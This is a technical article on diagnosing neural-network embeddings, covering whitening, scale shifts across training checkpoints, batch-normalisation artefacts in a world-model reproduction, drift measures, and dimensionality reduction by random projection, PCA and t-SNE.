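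Low-variance directions that are noise for judging what an image shows may be the best evidence that the image is unlike the training data. The squared length of a whitened embedding is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, a common score for detecting such inputs. Ahnouch and Elaachak tested this score on a smaller CLIP model, with everyday photographs from the COCO collection as the familiar set. It ranked a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one 89.5% of the time. The low-variance directions alone did so 89.6% of the time, and the leading directions alone 41.4%, which is worse than chance.

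If the small directions are noise, adding a constant to every eigenvalue before whitening limits how much they are magnified. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$. A direction with variance $\lambda$ then has variance $\lambda/(\lambda+\epsilon)$ after whitening, which is close to 1 for large directions, one half at $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and about 0.01 at $\lambda = 10^{-6}$. The right constant depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by 10 makes each eigenvalue 100 times larger, so the same $\epsilon$ suppresses small directions much less.

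It is better to check whether an embedding needs correcting before changing it. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 text encoders on seven datasets of sentence pairs and measured the share of variance in each encoder's largest coordinate. In GPT-2 the share was 41%, and two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. In the nine encoders where the share was above 1%, removing the ten leading directions raised the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the correct labels from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten encoders, it lowered the average correlation by 0.014, because the leading directions carried useful information.

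Changing the metric helped the same nine encoders. On these, Manhattan distance beat cosine similarity by 0.028, and a score based on the rank order of the coordinates beat it by 0.053. On the other ten, no alternative beat cosine similarity by a usable margin. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine similarity on both groups.

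## Scale shifts between training epochs

The corrections in the previous section use the statistics of one fixed set of embeddings. During training, each checkpoint produces a new set with different statistics. For example, coordinate 12 might have a standard deviation of 0.8 at epoch 5 and 2.4 at epoch 50. Such a change in the size of individual coordinates is a *scale shift*, and it can alter a Euclidean diagnostic even if the network classifies every input as before.

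### Uniform and unequal scaling

Suppose training multiplies coordinate $j$ of every embedding by its own positive factor $a_j$. The squared distance becomes

$$d'^2(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^2\,(x_j - y_j)^2 .$$

If every embedding is scaled by the same factor between epochs, all distances change by that factor and each point's neighbours stay in the same order, but decisions based on a fixed threshold can change. For example, a program that flags two photographs as duplicates when their embeddings are less than 1 unit apart will flag fewer pairs after every embedding doubles in length. The class means will also be twice as far apart, although the classes are no easier to separate.

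Scaling coordinates by unequal factors can change which point is nearest. For example, suppose a query is at $(0,0)$, a point of the same class is at $(1,2)$ and a point of another class is at $(3,0)$. The squared distances from the query are 5 and 9, so the nearest neighbour has the right label. If the second coordinate doubles, the point of the same class moves to $(1,4)$, the squared distances become 17 and 9, and the nearest neighbour has the wrong label. The order flips when the factor on the second coordinate exceeds $\sqrt2$. A classifier that thresholds only the first coordinate, at 2, gives the same answers before and after the scaling.

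The ranking can flip because the classmate is closer to the query in one coordinate and farther in the other. If one candidate were at least as close in every coordinate, no choice of scaling factors could make the other closer. With hundreds of coordinates, this is true of hardly any pair of candidates, so in principle some rescaling could reverse almost any comparison.

When distances concentrate, small differences between the factors can change which stored point is nearest. In the earlier example with 2,048 independent Gaussian coordinates and 1,000 stored points, the nearest neighbour is closer than the second nearest by about a quarter of a unit, or about 30 in squared distance. Each coordinate contributes a term with variance 12 to the difference between two such squared distances. If the squared factors $a_j^2$ vary around 1 with standard deviation $\tau$, independently of the embeddings,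 that difference typically changes by $\tau\sqrt{12m}$, or about $157\tau$. This change is about as large as the gap between the two neighbours when $\tau$ is 0.2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10% in the factors themselves.

### Which diagnostics survive which change

The table below shows whether each diagnostic keeps its value ("yes") when all the embeddings of one checkpoint undergo each of five kinds of change. If a diagnostic compares two checkpoints, the other stays the same. The kinds of change follow the classification by Klabunde and colleagues, and "rotation" includes reflection.

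| Diagnostic | Shift | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Per-coordinate scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two embeddings; Fréchet distance between two sets | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Euclidean neighbour order; relative contrast; class-distance normalised variance; participation ratio | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Neighbour order by cosine similarity | no | yes | yes | no | no |
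| Neighbour order after standardising with the checkpoint's own statistics | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Neighbour order after whitening with the checkpoint's own covariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Relative drift between checkpoints | no | no | no | no | no |
| One minus average cosine between checkpoints | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA; RSA on Euclidean distances; GULP | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
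| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear probe without a penalty on its weights | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear probe with such a penalty | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates one network's list of pairwise distances with another's. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that uniform scaling does not affect RSA, which correlates ranks, or linear CKA, whose denominator cancels the scaling. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of coordinates in two embeddings that correlate most strongly. GULP (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, *GULP*, 2022) is the largest difference, over all tasks of bounded size, between the predictions of two penalised linear probes, one on each embedding.

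Some of the entries depend on preprocessing. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that subtracting each coordinate's mean makes any measure invariant to shifts, and that rescaling the whole embedding makes it invariant to uniform scaling.

Only standardisation is invariant to per-coordinate scaling but not to every invertible linear map, and it is not invariant to rotation. Any measure with the first two properties must change under some rotation, because every invertible linear map is a rotation followed by a per-coordinate scaling and another rotation. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses this decomposition to prove that similarity scores based on the order of distances are not invariant to invertible linear maps. The proof then needs only one dataset in which scaling the coordinates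 unequally changes that order.

Kornblith objects that a measure unchanged by every invertible map cannot tell wide embeddings apart. GULP is a compromise that scales each embedding to a total variance of 1, then adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the covariance before inverting it, like the whitening with a constant in the previous section. At $\lambda = 0$, GULP reduces to a form of CCA.

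### Growth in length during training

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The network computes that probability from one score per class, called a logit. When the correct class already has the highest logit, doubling all the logits lowers the loss without changing the prediction. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proved that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent makes its weights grow without limit. In the same paper, a convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the norm of its last weight layer grew logarithmically. The validation loss eventually began to rise, although the share of misclassified validation images kept falling slowly.

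*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) explains how the gap between validation and training loss can widen while every prediction stays the same. As all logits grow together, the loss falls for correctly classified examples and rises for misclassified ones, which are more common in the validation set than in the training set. The loss gap therefore depends on scale, as an absolute distance does.

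Embeddings also grow during training, but not all by the same factor. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) trained an image classifier on some of the CIFAR-10 classes and found that the average embedding length increased substantially more for images from those classes than for images from unseen classes. Distances among familiar images would then grow faster than distances among unfamiliar ones. In a small linear network, *PLoP* (2025) found that embedding norms grew for the first 200 steps or so, much less at the input layer than at the second layer, and then stayed roughly stable.

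*Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2022) measures how much of each training update is pure rescaling. The networks classify a query by its squared Euclidean distance to the average embedding of each class, with smaller distances giving higher probabilities. If a query is 1 unit from the right class and 2 units from the only other one, the loss is 0.049. Doubling every distance cuts the loss to 0.000006 without changing the points' relative positions. A loss that uses only the ratio of the distances stays at 0.223.

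For embeddings $X$ before an update and $X'$ after it, both with the mean subtracted, they find the single factor $\hat\alpha$ that best turns $X$ into $X'$ and compute

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert X' - \hat\alpha X\rVert}{\lVert X' - X\rVert}.$$

The share of the squared movement that comes from rescaling is $1-\phi^2$. For a network with four convolutional layers that learned bird species from one example each, the average $\phi$ gives a share of about 5.5% under the ordinary loss and 0.2% under the ratio loss. For the deeper ResNet18, the share is about 0.4% under both. These figures describe single updates and come from one training run per setting. Over thousands of updates, rescalings that all go in the same direction add up, while other movements may partly cancel.

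Losses based on cosine similarity do not depend on embedding length, but training with them still changes it. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama et al., 2025) studies networks that learn from unlabelled images by giving two altered copies of the same image embeddings with similar directions. The gradient of the cosine is perpendicular to the embedding, because moving along the embedding would change only its length. By Pythagoras, a gradient step of size $s$ therefore increases the length from $\ell$ to $\sqrt{\ell^2+s^2}$.

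In practice, the network updates weights that all images share, and embedding lengths can grow or shrink. Draganov and colleagues tracked these lengths from epoch 1 to epoch 256 for two training methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. Without weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights toward zero, SimCLR's embeddings kept growing, but SimSiam's could shrink. With a suitable amount of weight decay, lengths fell gradually under both methods. The average distance between embeddings in these runs could therefore rise or fall depending on the training method and the weight decay setting.

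### Coordinates that change at different rates

Most large networks train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. A weight with a small but steady gradient therefore moves almost as fast as one with a large gradient. Because Adam normalises each weight's update separately, it also gives the coordinate axes a special role, which most of the architecture does not. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites Elhage and colleagues, who ruled out two other causes and attributed the alignment of outliers with single coordinates to this normalisation.

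The paper's own measurements support this. In the language model Pythia-410M, the raw gradients that sustain the large coordinates are about 100 times too weak to withstand weight decay, but they are strong enough after AdamW's normalisation. The paper also reports results from a 51-million-parameter model trained for the study, with the same 24 sequences passed through each checkpoint. Each coordinate's size was measured at the *sink token*, usually the first in a text, which collects attention not needed elsewhere. All 98 sizeable coordinates at layer 2 rose and then declined, as did 382 of 398 at layer 5. Larger coordinates tended to peak later, so between two checkpoints some grow while others shrink. At the end of training, the eight largest still had between 78% and 89% of their peak size.

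If the spreads of two coordinates across inputs shrank by those two factors, the coordinates' relative weight in a squared distance would change by about 30%. It is uncertain whether the spread scales with the size, since the values at the sink token are nearly the same for all texts.

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked the largest activation in all nine sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each. They divided it by the median activation, averaged over ten text sequences. There were no outliers at initialisation, but by the end of training the ratio had reached 83 in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 in the one with 1.4 billion and 3,200 in the one with 12 billion. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio peaked within the first 60,000 of 143,000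 steps and then fell. In the middle layers, it was still rising at the end. The same two checkpoints could therefore show the ratio falling in one layer and rising in another.

The ratio of the largest activation to the median can be misleading. At layer 5 of the 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the ratio continued its steady rise to about 400 because the median was falling faster.

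These studies track vector lengths, a few large coordinates or the values at one token. No published study seems to report the standard deviation of every coordinate of an embedding layer at each epoch, so it is unclear how often unequal scaling reverses the order of neighbours in ordinary training. This makes curves of class separation hard to interpret. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) measured class separation every eight epochs in image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Under ordinary cross-entropy it peaked at epoch 32 and then fell, while under every other loss it was highest at the last checkpoint. The classes may really have become less separated after epoch 32, but unequal scaling could produce a similar curve.

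### Batch normalisation

Some scale shifts come from how a researcher runs the network. During training, a *batch normalisation* layer standardises each of its inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch. At evaluation it uses stored values instead, usually a running average over recent training batches. The same photograph can therefore get different embeddings in training and evaluation modes. The two embeddings agree closely only if the stored statistics match those the current weights produce.

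*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) found that running averages estimate the true statistics poorly before a model converges, especially with large training batches. With small batches, the estimates stay poor even after convergence, partly because small batches give noisy statistics. *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) plotted the statistics of one layer of an image classifier during training and found them far less stable with batches of 2 than with batches of 32.

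### The LeWorldModel reproduction

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, describes how stale batch normalisation statistics affected a reproduction of LeWorldModel on the Two-Room task. LeWorldModel's encoder ends in a projection network that contains a batch normalisation layer. Singh rebuilt the model from the published paper and code and trained it four times, for ten epochs each. In three of the runs, the validation loss showed no trend and swung between epochs by more than its average value. Singh took this for a failure to converge and reported it as one for a week. The training loss in the same log file was flat or falling in every run.

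To find the cause, Singh scored two fixed checkpoints in both modes, on new video clips and on clips from the training set. One checkpoint came from the released configuration, and the other from a run that also followed four conventions, such as pixel and action scaling, that Singh found only in the authors' code.

| Checkpoint | Evaluation mode, new clips | Training mode, new clips | Evaluation mode, training clips | Training mode, training clips |
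|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released configuration | 1.46 | 0.308 | 1.48 | 0.298 |
| Corrected pipeline | 4.60 | 0.0151 | 4.55 | 0.0149 |

The mode changes the loss by a factor of about 5 in the first row and about 300 in the second. Singh's choice of clips hardly matters, so the network had not overfitted.

In the corrected checkpoint, the stored variance of the normalisation layer was 0.00019. Its square root is about 0.014, so evaluation mode multiplies any mismatch between stored and current statistics by about 72. Outputs normally have a standard deviation of 1, but if the mean of one input has moved by 0.03 since the layer stored it, the output is off by about 2.2, a squared error of 4.7. The penalty against collapse was also much larger in evaluation mode, at 156.5 compared with 1.4 in training mode.

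A small stored variance does harm only while the weights are moving. One run accidentally swept the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ down to $10^{-7}$ and back up. At the lowest rate, the layer still amplified mismatches by a factor of 78, but the two losses agreed exactly because the weights had almost stopped moving and the running average had caught up. As the learning rate rose again, the ratio of the losses rose to 186.

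The official checkpoint did not have the problem. Its stored variance was 0.0172, which gives an amplification of 7.6, and its loss in evaluation mode was only 1.09 times its loss in training mode. Singh does not know why the variances differ so much. Training length is the obvious candidate, since the official repository specifies 100 epochs, but Singh did not test it.

Singh's repair reset the stored statistics and averaged them again over 100 to 200 training batches, without changing any weights. For the released configuration, the loss in evaluation mode fell from 1.46 to 0.306, which matches the training-mode value. For the corrected pipeline, it fell from 4.60 to 0.0086. This is lower than the training-mode loss of 0.0150, probably because training mode also switches off random units (dropout). On a checkpoint whose statistics were already right, the same procedure changed the loss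 by less than 2%.

Recalibration also raised the effective rank of the embeddings, which Singh computes as the participation ratio. It rose from 16.5 to 67.8 out of 192 for the corrected model and from 11.9 to 18.6 for the released configuration. Stale statistics rescale and offset each input of the layer separately, and some inputs probably grew so much that a few directions held most of the variance. Singh at first compared a repaired checkpoint with an unrepaired one, which exaggerated the difference in effective rank between the two training pipelines.

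A linear probe recovered the agent's position almost perfectly from these embeddings with or without the repair, because it standardised its inputs, so its results showed little sign of the problem. Planning uses latent distances directly and was far more sensitive. Recalibrating the checkpoint that was already calibrated changed the outcome of 7 of 50 planning episodes. The artefact also distorted the choice of checkpoint. Singh's program kept the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which in the run with the accidental sweep was the one whose stored statistics happened to be up to date.

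The corrected model reached 47 of 50 goals and the authors' released checkpoint reached 42 of the same 50, a difference that could be due to chance. All of Singh's results come from a single seed on one simple task. They show a mechanism and how large its effect can be, but not how common it is. For instance, *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) reports that recalibrating with either real or generated images was not strictly necessary.

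### Frozen and refitted statistics

Anyone who standardises embeddings at several checkpoints has to choose between frozen and refitted statistics, as in batch normalisation. *Frozen* statistics are computed from a reference set of inputs at one checkpoint and applied to all the others. *Refitted* statistics are recomputed from the same inputs at each checkpoint. If training multiplies coordinate $j$ by $a_j$, frozen statistics leave a factor of $a_j^2$ in that coordinate's contribution to the squared distance, while refitted statistics cancel it.

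Neither per-epoch nor frozen statistics are right in every case. Suppose one coordinate separates two equally common classes and has variance 1 within each. The class means are 2 apart at epoch 5 and 6 apart at epoch 50, so the coordinate's total variance rises from 2 to 10. Another coordinate contains only noise and triples in size over the same period. The table gives each coordinate's contribution to squared distance after standardisation, with the frozen statistics taken at epoch 5.

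| Change from epoch 5 to epoch 50 | Frozen statistics | Refitted statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gap between the class means, as they move apart | 2 → 18 | 2 → 3.6 |
| Average squared difference in the noise coordinate | 2 → 18 | 2 → 2 |

With frozen statistics, real learning looks the same as a meaningless change of scale. Refitting the statistics at each epoch removes the change of scale but also hides most of the learning, because a wider gap between classes increases the standard deviation that divides it. After refitting, the squared gap in one coordinate cannot exceed 4, however far apart the classes move. The average squared distance over the reference set is $2m$ at every epoch, so it cannot be used to measure growth.

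Neighbour-based diagnostics usually need refitted statistics, while measuring how far a representation has moved needs frozen ones. Reporting the ratio of each coordinate's standard deviation to its standard deviation at the reference checkpoint shows the scale shift. A linear probe on held-out inputs can then help distinguish learning from rescaling, because rescaling hardly affects it.

Frozen statistics have the problem that Singh ran into. A coordinate that was nearly constant at the reference checkpoint has a tiny divisor, which can inflate its later values. A floor under the divisor limits this. The reference checkpoint should also not be too early. In Pythia-410M, the three coordinates that ended up largest held the top three ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward. Three training seeds of that model shared none of their top three coordinates, so statistics from one seed are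 little use for another.

Refitted statistics need the same inputs at every checkpoint, or a change in the mix of classes will look like a change in the network. They also cost extra forward passes, which matters when one refits often. *CaRe-BN* (2025), on networks that learn by trial and error, recomputes the statistics at fixed intervals from $M$ batches with means $\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$:

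$$\hat\mu = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mu_j, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2\right) - \hat\mu^2 .$$

Averaging only the batch variances misses the differences between batch means. For example, two batches with variance 1 and means 0 and 2 have a pooled variance of 2. Refitting a whitening matrix or a learned projection at every checkpoint involves the same trade-off, with many more numbers to estimate.

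Dividing a distance by another from the same checkpoint removes the effect of uniform scaling. Before each evaluation, Singh measured the distance between the embeddings of newly rendered frames and real ones, and stopped if the median exceeded 1. Real and re-rendered frames were about 0.01 apart. Frames from a simplified, low-resolution copy of the environment were 61 away, although a position probe tested on real frames had scored above 0.99 throughout. The threshold of 1 suits only embeddings of that scale. Dividing both distances by 2.43, the typical distance between neighbouring real frames, gives 0.004 and 25, which would stay the same if every embedding doubled in length.

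### Measuring drift between checkpoints

All five transformations in the table change the relative drift that Wu uses, so a large value is not enough to tell which of them occurred. Gürsoy, Haddad and Bothorel (2021), in *Alignment and stability of embeddings*, split drift into four errors by removing one kind of change at a time. They designed the method for networks of people or documents that evolve over time, but it requires only two matched sets of embeddings.

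Let $r$ be the average distance of the embeddings from their mean at the first checkpoint and $r'$ the same at the second. The *translation error* is $t/(1+t)$, where $t$ is the distance between the two means divided by $r+r'$. The *rotation error* is $\lVert R-I\rVert/(2\sqrt m)$, where $R$ is the rotation matrix that best maps the first set onto the second after both are centred, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The *scale error* is $|r-r'|/(r+r')$. For the *stability error*, the centred and rotated sets are divided by $r$ and $r'$ respectively. The error is the average, over all inputs, of the distance between an input's two vectors divided by the sum of their lengths. All four errors lie between 0 and 1. Gürsoy and colleagues treat only the shift and the rotation as misalignment, because a change of scale alters the distances between points.

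This works well for uniform growth. If every centred embedding doubles in length, the scale error is $1/3$ and the rotation and stability errors are zero. But unequal scaling affects all four errors. If the second coordinate doubles for the points $(7,9)$, $(1,3)$, $(5,5)$ and $(3,7)$ from the first section, the translation error is 0.45, the scale error 0.23 and the stability error 0.16. The best rotation is about 15 degrees, which gives a rotation error of 0.13 even though the points have not rotated.

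The measure $\phi$ of Kim and colleagues, applied to the same points, attributes half of the squared movement to uniform growth by a factor of 1.5 and leaves the rest unexplained. Fitting a separate factor for each coordinate, here 1 and 2, explains all of the movement. The residual of such a fit is a simple test for scale shift, since it is small when rescaling accounts for most of the movement and large when something else changed as well. The test assumes that coordinate $j$ plays the same role at both checkpoints, so it suits neighbouring checkpoints of one run but does not work across seeds.

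Studies that compare checkpoints often use measures that ignore uniform scaling, such as CKA and RSA. Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026), in *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*, continued the training of a Finnish language model on medical and other texts. They passed the same validation texts through the original and updated models and compared the embeddings at all 13 levels with CKA, RSA and a Procrustes measure. They also trained classifiers on the raw embeddings, including a nearest-neighbour vote, and used cross-validation to choose between cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. If the chosen metric differed between the two models, part of any difference in accuracy would come from the change of metric. Running both metrics on both models would separate this effect from that of the continued training.

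## Dimensionality reduction without labels

When the distances between embeddings are nearly equal, researchers often reduce the number of dimensions before computing a diagnostic. The argument for doing so has four premises.

1. The distances have concentrated.
2. Their concentration makes the diagnostic unreliable.
3. Removing dimensions spreads the distances out again.
4. Distances that are more spread out give a better diagnostic.

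The first two premises can fail, because correlated coordinates can keep distances spread out and concentration within classes can even help a nearest-neighbour vote.

Removing dimensions usually spreads distances out relative to their mean. For Gaussian embeddings, the relative variance of the squared distance is 2 divided by the participation ratio, and dropping the lowest-variance directions never raises this ratio.

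Dimensionality reduction can increase relative variance while discarding most of the information in an embedding. One random coordinate of a standard Gaussian embedding has a participation ratio of 1, which gives the largest relative variance the formula allows, but it contains almost nothing of what the embedding encodes. A method that maximized relative variance alone would keep only that coordinate. Durrant and Kabán suggested relative variance as a possible objective for methods that counter concentration, but they also warned that careless use of such methods can do harm.

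A reduction therefore helps only if it removes noise and keeps the directions that matter to the diagnostic. Without labels, a method needs another way to choose what to keep. Random projection picks directions at random, principal component analysis uses variance, and the plotting methods t-SNE and UMAP use near neighbours.

### Random projection

Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that any set of $n$ points fits into a space of surprisingly few dimensions with its distances almost intact. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give a version with an explicit constant. Choose an error $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. For any $n$ points in $m$ dimensions, there is a linear map $f$ to $r$ dimensions such that every pair satisfies

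$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2 \le \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2,$$

provided that

$$r \ge \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

The original dimension $m$ does not appear in the bound.

The map projects the points onto a random $r$-dimensional subspace and multiplies the result by $\sqrt{m/r}$ to compensate for the lost length. For two points at unit distance, the length of their projected difference before rescaling has the same distribution as the length of the first $r$ coordinates of a random point on the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^m$. The square of that length is rarely far from $r/m$. If $r$ meets the bound, the probability that a pair's squared distance has a relative error greater than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2/n^2$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so all of them stay within the tolerance with probability at least $1/n$. One can redraw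 the subspace until they all do, or choose a slightly larger $r$, which makes the first draw very likely to succeed.

For 1,000 points, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound is 332 dimensions at $\varepsilon=0.5$, 1,595 at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 5,921 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The last figure is too large to help reduce 2,048-dimensional data. The bound covers the worst of nearly 500,000 pairs, and the error for a typical pair is much smaller. Projecting from 2,048 to 332 dimensions changes a typical pair's squared distance by about 7%.

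No other method can do much better for every set of points. Larsen and Nelson (2016) proved in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that some sets need on the order of $\log(\varepsilon^2 n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions, even if the map is nonlinear. Jain (2026) proved in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* that a linear map to a constant times $\log(2+\varepsilon^2 n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions is enough for every set.

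A map that preserves all distances also preserves their lack of contrast. If the nearest of 1,000 points is 61 units from a query and the farthest is 67, they are still about 61 and 67 units away after the projection. The projection may, however, change the order of close neighbours. In this example, the squared distances to the nearest and second-nearest points differ by only 0.8%, so the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees their order only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.4%, for which its bound is about 3.5 million dimensions.

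With far fewer dimensions than the lemma requires, a random projection does increase contrast, but it loses the signal at the same rate. In the model of two classes with equal noise in every direction, a random subspace keeps on average a share $r/m$ of the squared gap $D^2$ between the class means. In units of the within-class standard deviation of the squared distance, the gap becomes

$$\frac{D^2\,(r/m)}{s^2\sqrt{8r}} = \frac{D^2}{s^2\sqrt{8m}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{r}{m}}.$$

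With $D=8$, $s=1$, $m=2{,}048$ and $r=8$, the last factor is $1/16$. The standard deviation of the squared distance rises from 3% to 50% of its mean, while the gap falls from 0.5 standard deviations to about 0.03. A random query is nearer to a random member of its own class than to a random member of the other class about 51% of the time, compared with 66% in the full space. If the eight directions include the line through the class means, the squared distances within a class still have a standard deviation of 50% of their mean, but the gap is 8 standard deviations.

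Random projection does save computation, because each distance needs $r$ terms instead of $m$. The map does not depend on the data, so one can choose it before seeing any embeddings. Multiplying by a large random matrix is slow, so Bandeira and colleagues also describe a faster version. It flips the sign of each coordinate at random, applies a fast Fourier transform or a similar rotation, and keeps a random sample of the resulting coordinates.

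The first two steps, the random signs and the rotation, matter for embeddings with rogue dimensions. If one coordinate holds most of a vector's length, a random sample of the raw coordinates either includes that coordinate or misses nearly all the length. The two steps spread the length over all the coordinates, so a random sample can represent it. They preserve the original distances, including the excessive weight of the rogue dimension.

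### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, called principal components, and projects the data onto those with the largest eigenvalues. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, that no other linear projection to the same number of dimensions retains more variance. Researchers who use PCA to prepare data for further analysis often keep 10 to 100 components.

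PCA improves a diagnostic if the useful directions have more variance than the noise and there are enough embeddings to find them. The standard way to study the second condition is the *spiked covariance model*, in which all directions have the same noise variance except one, which has some extra variance. With $n$ samples in $m$ dimensions, both large, the leading component of the sample points partly in the right direction only if

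$$\text{extra variance} > \text{noise variance}\times\sqrt{m/n}.$$

Below this threshold, the first principal component is essentially a random direction. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, proved this without assuming a Gaussian signal, so the result also covers a signal that takes only two values, as with two classes. Two equally common classes whose means are $D$ apart add a variance of $D^2/4$ along the line between them, so PCA needs more than $16\,m s^4/D^4$ embeddings for its first component to begin to align with that line.

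Nadler also derived how well the component matches the true direction. Let $\beta$ be the extra variance divided by the noise variance, and $\gamma=m/n$. Above the threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between them is

$$\frac{1-\gamma/\beta^2}{1+\gamma/\beta}.$$

The component also retains this share of the squared gap between the classes. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* has the same formula. Bandeira and colleagues print a different denominator, probably by mistake. With 2,048 coordinates and noise variance 1, the requirements are as follows.

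| Gap between class means $D$ | Extra variance | Embeddings at the threshold | Embeddings needed to retain half the squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 144 |
| 4 | 4 | 128 | 768 |
| 2 | 1 | 2,048 | 6,144 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 32,768 | 73,728 |

The formulas describe a limit, so the smallest counts are rough. At finite sizes, Nadler found a related effect, which he called loss of tracking, but no sharp threshold. As the noise grows, the largest eigenvalue due to noise can exceed the one due to the signal, and the leading component then suddenly loses its connection to the signal.

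PCA works very well at $D=8$. With 1,000 embeddings, the leading component retains 88% of the squared gap, so keeping eight components gives new points a gap of about 7 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 in the full space. At $D=1$, PCA needs tens of thousands of embeddings to find a direction that still separates the classes poorly, because even a threshold along the exact line between the means classifies only 69% of points correctly.

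Rare classes are harder to find. A class that makes up a share $\pi$ of the data adds a variance of $\pi(1-\pi)D^2$. For $\pi = 0.01$ and $D = 8$, the threshold is about 5,100 embeddings, of which only about 51 belong to the class.

### When variance is a poor guide

If all directions have equal variance, the data has no structure for PCA to detect, but the components' sample variances will still differ. With 1,000 embeddings from a standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions, the true variance in every direction is 1, but the leading component has a sample variance of about 5.9. A steeply falling plot of sample eigenvalues is therefore weak evidence of structure.

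Bandeira and colleagues describe a check to help decide how many components to keep. The check shuffles each coordinate separately across the inputs, which destroys the correlations but preserves each coordinate's variance. It then keeps only the components of the real data whose variance exceeds the largest component variance in the shuffled data. This check is a natural fit for world models such as LeWorldModel, whose training pushes embeddings toward equal variance in all directions.

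PCA also fails if directions unrelated to the diagnostic have more variance than the useful ones. Suppose that 20 of the 2,048 directions in the two-class model encode something like lighting and have variance 25, while the gap between the classes is still 8. The total variance along the line between the class means is 17, so this line ranks 21st by variance. PCA gives poor results here even with unlimited data, when it finds every direction exactly.

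| Directions kept | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 0.19 |
| The 8 with the most variance | 0 |
| The 21 with the most variance | 0.20 |
| All except the 20 with the most variance | 0.50 |

Keeping 21 components retains the whole class gap and removes almost all the directions, but it barely improves on the full space because the lighting directions cause most of the variation in distance. Removing the leading directions works better than keeping them, as it did for the text encoders with a dominant coordinate that Parupudi tested. In those encoders, PCA would have kept the directions whose removal helped.

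Standardising the coordinates before PCA removes the advantage of a single large coordinate, but not that of a large group of correlated ones. Whitening the components that PCA keeps gives them equal weight, but it also shrinks the class direction. Neither step recovers a direction that PCA has dropped. Radovanović and colleagues also found that PCA does not reliably remove hubs.

### t-SNE and UMAP plots

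Researchers often plot embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Clusters that were hard to detect from the original distances may be far apart in the plot. This separation does not make the plotted distances a reliable diagnostic, so measuring class separation in two dimensions can be misleading.

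To make a plot, t-SNE first turns the distances from each point into probabilities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between embeddings $i$ and $j$,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The method chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that the probabilities cover a fixed effective number of neighbours, called the *perplexity*. It also computes probabilities from the distances in the plot, then moves the plotted points to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together.

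Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in t-SNE's input similarities by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, so the factor cancels. In the two-class model with 2,048 coordinates, noise adds 4,096 to every squared distance, which does not affect these similarities. A plot can therefore show classes that a ratio of average distances barely shows. For the same reason, the width of the gap in the plot does not indicate how well the embeddings separate the classes.

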